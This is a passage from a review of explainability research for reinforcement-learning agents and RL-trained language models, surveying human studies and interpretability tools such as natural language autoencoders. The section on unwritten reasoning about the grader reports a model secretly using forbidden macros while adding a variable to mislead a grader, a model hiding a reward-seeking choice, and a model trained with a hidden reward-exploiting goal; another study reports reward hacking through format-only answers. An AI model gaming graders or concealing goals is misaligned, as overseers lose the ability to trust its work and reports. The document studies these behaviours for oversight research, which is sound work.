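Saliency maps have a better record for exposing faults than for helping people predict what an agent will do. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) trained a Breakout agent to rely on coloured dots that hinted at the right move. After watching ordinary videos of the agent, 67.7% of people thought it mainly used the ball, but when they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% of them named the dots. A map is well suited to this kind of fault because the agent was looking at something it should have ignored. It would be less useful for the Pong shortcut, where it highlights the ball and both paddles anyway.

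In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They added a second network that works backwards. It takes the action the user wanted and the state that action would have led to, and generates an image of the state the agent should have been in to choose that action.

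The agents had learned to make coffee from unusual ingredients such as lava in a small game world that never changed during training. The researchers then removed, moved or blocked an object, which made the agents fail. The 70 participants saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. All participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from 16 possible combinations.

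| Change | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The people with generated images also reported a lower workload, and both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure.

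This is a large improvement, but the setup suits the method unusually well. The researchers deliberately made the agents unable to cope with change, so every failure resulted from a difference from the training world. The generated images resemble that world, so people could find the cause by comparing two pictures. An ordinary screenshot from training might have helped just as much, but no group in the study received one. The method also belongs to neither route, since it returns an image without named concepts or rules.

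Amitai, Amir and Avni's *ASQ-IT* (2025), by contrast, lets users search for an agent's faults using named concepts. They choose conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4", and the system finds matching clips of the agent driving. After about ten minutes of training, people without a background in logic could match queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, around 90% of answers were correct. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring conditions that applied to the whole clip.

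In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent. Those who could ask for clips did better than those who watched a fixed selection, and they used the system to test their own theories. This system uses words only to find clips, so users still have to work out why the agent behaves as it does.

### Telling a safe agent from an unsafe one

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of explaining agents that have to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interferes with some of their actions. The first gives the expected reward and expected risk for selected states. The second is a graph of the whole policy, in which each node groups similar states and has a label in words, and arrows show the agent's actions. The third, also called xSRL, adds the expected reward and risk to the graph.

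The researchers assigned 270 people to nine groups of 30, one for each combination of the three explanations and three ways of making the agent safer. Each person considered two agents, one with protection and one without, and answered questions about what each would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. They then chose the safer agent. The last column averages the three groups for each explanation.

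| Explanation | Correct, unsafe agents | Correct, safe agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk numbers | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with numbers (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but their evidence is slight. It beat the plain graph only for safe agents, by about ten correct answers out of 270. The plain graph was slightly better at helping people choose the safer agent.

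The study also lacked a control group that received no explanation. All participants had watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, and the videos alone may have been enough to answer some of the questions.

The graphs did not describe the agents very accurately either. They predicted the right action 63.4% of the time for an agent that was not under attack, and only about a third of the time for the protected agents. People may have learned the general course of events from the graphs, but they could not have relied on them to predict individual actions.

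### Working with an agent

When people work alongside an agent, reading an explanation takes attention away from the task. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in Minecraft with a simulated robot that collected materials. Some saw a short phrase about what the robot was doing, some saw its complete decision trees with the current path highlighted, and some saw neither.

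In a preliminary experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions whenever it paused. Explanations helped them answer questions about how the robot made decisions and what it would do next, but didn't help them notice what was going on. In the building task, only novices benefited from explanations, and the fuller ones tended to overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without.

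These trees had only four leaves each, and they were completely faithful explanations because the researchers had written them by hand as the robot's actual policy. A short, accurate explanation can therefore still make a team slower. A surrogate with hundreds of nodes would probably be harder to read during a task, though it could still be useful before or after.

The largest test of concept bottlenecks involved classifiers rather than agents. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 705 people either to identify fraudulent emails or to tell apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly.

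| Help from the model | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, any help from the model improved people's accuracy, and seeing the concepts added little. With sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. People who changed at least one concept were 86% accurate, significantly more than those who saw only the model's answer. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did, and those who did may have done better because they were more motivated.

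Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people change them when given the chance. "Striped chest" is easier to recognise than "time pressure" in an email. Many game concepts, such as the height of a ball, would also be easy to recognise. But an agent may make several decisions a second, which leaves people no time to correct a concept before the agent acts.

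There is less evidence from games. Bogani and colleagues discuss two small studies. In a 2023 study by Das and others, with 15 people per group, concept-based explanations helped people improve at two game-like tasks. In a 2025 study by Furby and others, with 13 people per group, changing concepts gave some benefit in blackjack.

### When more trust is a bad sign

More trust helps only if the agent deserves it. In the coffee study, people who saw the generated images reported significantly more trust and satisfaction, although every agent they watched had failed. They may have been rating the failure reports rather than the agents. But if a good explanation of an agent's faults leads an operator to trust the faulty agent more, accidents could become more likely.

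Bogani and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. People who had changed concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could do better than a novice. This may have been sensible, since they had seen the model misjudge concepts. A useful measure would compare trust in good and bad agents and test whether an explanation widens the gap. The task of choosing the safer agent comes closer to this than a trust questionnaire does.

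### Has anyone compared the two routes?

None of these studies cleanly compares semantic augmentation with a symbolic surrogate of the same neural policy. Towers and colleagues explained the same agents in four ways, but none was a surrogate. Boggess and colleagues asked people to predict a rescue team's behaviour, but both methods they compared describe behaviour in a supplied vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues compared texts, most of which came from the same tree or from a language model.

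The xSRL study comes closest to comparing the two routes. It compares numerical explanations similar to reward decomposition with a graph that acts as a kind of surrogate for the policy. The graph did better for both safe and unsafe agents. But it covers the whole policy, while the numbers cover only selected states, so its advantage may come from showing more of the agent's behaviour. The graph also mixes the two routes, because its nodes are labelled with human concepts.

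A fairer test could use a Pong agent known to follow the opponent's paddle. One group would see the values of named concepts and how much each affects the action, another would see a small decision tree, and a third would see only videos. All three groups would predict the agent's moves, first in normal play and then with the opponent's paddle frozen. Only the predictions with the paddle frozen would show which groups had learned that the agent follows it.

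## Do the two routes work for language models trained with reinforcement learning?

Chatbots and coding agents run on language models, which first learn to predict text and are then usually trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence on how this further training changes the network comes from semantic augmentation. Researchers taking the symbolic route have built readable models of the reward and of the order in which agents take steps, but these models do not reproduce the network's own choices.

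### When the policy writes text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is all the text so far, and an action is the next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If the model can use software, researchers may instead count a whole tool call, such as running a program's tests, as one action. The reward often comes only at the end. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Developers often score responses to open-ended requests with a second network, called a reward model.

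Surrogates like the Pong tree depend on a short list of features and a handful of actions. A short list of features can't describe arbitrary text, and a language model selects each token from tens of thousands. Fidelity is also harder to define, because a surrogate could produce different tokens from the model it approximates and still produce an answer with the same meaning.

The Pong networks learned to play from reward, but a language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, so finding a concept in the finished model doesn't show that the model learned it during reinforcement learning. To show that, researchers have to compare the model before and after this training.

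### Labels for features

A sparse autoencoder for a large language model can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses one language model to label each feature of another, and five ways to score the labels.

Researchers disagree about whether this extra dictionary is necessary. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can understand most of a network's own neurons directly. Another alternative, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, using an average of how strongly activity there affects later activity. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that sorting the activity into clusters first, and discarding those that give poor readings, recovers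 the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Translating activity into text

Other methods produce sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an activation oracle as a language model that receives another model's activity in place of some words in its prompt and answers a question about that activity. But the question itself may suggest an answer. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activity, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such failures for particular concepts.

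Natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one in four steps:

1. They record the target model's activity $h$ at one layer while it reads text.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns $h$ into a description.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into numbers, $\hat{h}$, without seeing $h$.
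4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and trains the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

Both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. The score is the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

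where $\bar{h}$ is the average activity. Like the $r^2$ of the chess probes, it is 1 for a perfect result. Training raised it from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 on three Claude models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares numbers rather than claims, so a false description can score well if it leads the reconstructor to the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and claims about the model's reasoning may be wrong more or less often.

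They also looked for a hidden code between the two copies by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Editing a description of a model's activity tests whether the model uses the information described. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme to a mouse theme, reconstructed the activity from both descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is reasonable evidence of planning, but it concerns language models in general, because the experiment doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of earlier training.

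### What reinforcement learning changes inside

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, made the necessary comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers in a prescribed format, and saved 13 versions during training. They trained a single autoencoder on all the versions together, because with separate autoencoders, feature 7 in one would be unrelated to feature 7 in another. They then measured how much each feature's average activity changed.

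Only about ten features changed much. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting, while those that weakened responded to things like the objects and units in a problem. To test whether the stronger features mattered, the researchers added their directions to the original model's activity.

| Model | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Right format |
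|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before, with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features had about the same effect as the training, while adding random directions did not. (According to the paper's abstract, adding the features recovers around 80% of the gain, but in these figures it recovers slightly more than 100%.) The middle column barely changed, so the model had mainly learned to put answers where the grader would find them. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. The model from before the training solved all 29 when they gave it 64 attempts at each.

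Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The trained model depends on a group of features for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. But holding the arithmetic features active in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained in training, so the ability can't consist of those features alone.

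These checks are careful but cover a narrow case. The autoencoder fails to reconstruct about half the variance in the activity, so it could miss important changes. The researchers trained it on activity at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, but used it to label what happens during the answer. Removing features gave inconclusive results in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the abstract, the researchers also announce a test of whether reinforcement learning can create entirely new features, but the paper gives no results for it.

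Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained two Qwen models both ways on the same mathematics data. They then used a crosscoder, an autoencoder that gives each feature a separate direction in each model, and measured how far a feature $k$ belongs to the trained model:

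$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{trained}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{trained}} \rVert_1}.$$

A value of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the trained model has it. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few near either extreme. This fits the finding of Du and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what is already in the model.

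Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why training on mathematics improved answers on other subjects. They selected questions that each model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it, and found 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that were more active in every subject after training. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the answers.

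This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the trained model starts with every selected question right and the original model starts with every one wrong. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the trained model's score and raise the original's. Many of the questions have four or five options, so random answers would correct 20% to 25% of the original model's mistakes on those questions. The paper's main text doesn't report results for random features, the obvious comparison. However, the effects had the same direction on two other sets of questions that were not used to choose the features.

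The two studies also differ on timing. Du and colleagues found that 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, but Shi and colleagues found that the most distinctive features kept changing until late in training. The difference may come partly from the method, because Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder for each saved version of the model.

Reward can also guide the search for features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trains autoencoders on high-reward and low-reward answers to look for features of good reasoning. Such features may only indicate whether a solution is complete, which is the confound named in the title.

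### Unwritten reasoning about the grader

Translating a model's internal activity into text has also revealed behaviour that matters for reinforcement learning. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to indicate that it hadn't. Its written output didn't mention a grader, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translation included a description of the variable as a way to mislead a grader.

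They tested a similar case in Claude Opus 4.6 by asking for an odd number while the system prompt stated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text translation of the model's activity at a single token, and added the resulting difference to that activity. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably altered something the model uses to decide. But the reward was only described in the prompt, so the test doesn't show what earlier reinforcement learning taught the model.

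In another test, an automated investigator had to find the hidden goal of a Claude model that researchers had trained, partly with reinforcement learning, to exploit flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with translated activity and in under 3% with other tools.

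The successes may not all come from reading the activity, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model and could already have contained the secret. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related criticism that some published results reflect the explaining model's own processing rather than the studied model's. This may not matter to an investigator who wants only to uncover the goal, but it matters when judging whether an explanation is faithful to the studied model.

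The clearest success in finding a cause involved supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The translations referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect the supervised training data. They found prompts in that data that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

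### From full explanations to usable tools

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly seek a complete account of a network's mechanisms. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

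Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activity directly, because written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Natural language autoencoders are one such tool, but Anthropic warns that their descriptions can be wrong, and its researchers try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. A natural language autoencoder also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so Anthropic considers it impractical to use on every token of a long transcript.

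### Readable models of the reward

On the symbolic side, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) replaces a neural reward model with a weighted sum. A language model scores each response on up to 89 named criteria, and the reward for response $y$ is

$$r(y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(y),$$

where $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for honesty, 0.3 for clarity and −0.5 for dangerous detail. A response with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 gets 0.75, and one with 0.5, 1 and 0.4 gets 0.40. The first wins by 0.35, of which honesty contributes 0.30, danger 0.20 and clarity −0.15. (These numbers are invented.) This is the same kind of explanation as reward decomposition gives for a game agent, except that it covers a whole response instead of an expected return.

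The sum approximates a language model's ranking of responses according to written principles. It doesn't approximate the policy that is later trained on the reward. For two of the three models in the study, the sum agreed with neural reward models about as often as those reward models agreed with one another. For the third, it agreed less often. The individual scores also remain opaque, as they do in a concept bottleneck whose concept predictor is a neural network. The same model supplied the scores and the ranking, which may have made the ranking easier to fit.

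Researchers can also study a neural reward model directly, which is semantic augmentation of the reward rather than a surrogate for it. The reward model's last step usually multiplies each of the network's final activations by a weight and adds up the results. *reward-lens* (2026) uses this to calculate how much each part of the network contributes to a score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies. They found that the models are less interchangeable than people assume, and that some are biased against certain identity groups.

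A readable reward shows what training encourages, which may differ from what the policy learns. Pong's reward is very simple, but agents still learned to follow the opponent's paddle. Du and colleagues used an equally clear reward, but in one long run the model learned to respond to its training problems with only an answer in the right format. Its average response length fell from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, although it still wrote normal solutions to new problems.

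### Automata from agents' logs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) fits an automaton to a language-model agent's recorded runs by noting which steps directly follow which. If a coding agent's runs look like "search, edit, test, edit, test, submit", the automaton allows "edit" or "submit" after "test", but only "edit" after "search". The method takes milliseconds and has no settings to tune. Researchers can use the automaton to predict the agent's next step, predict failures and stop a run early.

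*ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to sort raw actions and observations into categories, then learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. Its main example is an agent that tests computer systems for security weaknesses. Software can analyse such a chain automatically, much as PRISM did for the drones. But if the language model puts an action in the wrong category, the analysis will describe something the agent didn't do.

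These automata approximate the order of steps in a log, which depends on the environment as well as the policy. Whether a coding agent edits or submits after a test depends largely on whether the test passed, so an automaton that records only the steps mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses. The Moore machines that Koul and colleagues extracted from Atari agents separated the two by treating each observation as an input and each action as an output. They were also built from the network's internal activity, whereas a log doesn't record that activity or the options the agent rejected.

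There is therefore little evidence that the symbolic route explains policies trained with reinforcement learning. An automaton built from logs would work equally well for an agent without such training. To attribute a pattern to reinforcement learning, researchers would have to build automata for the same model on the same tasks, before and after the training.
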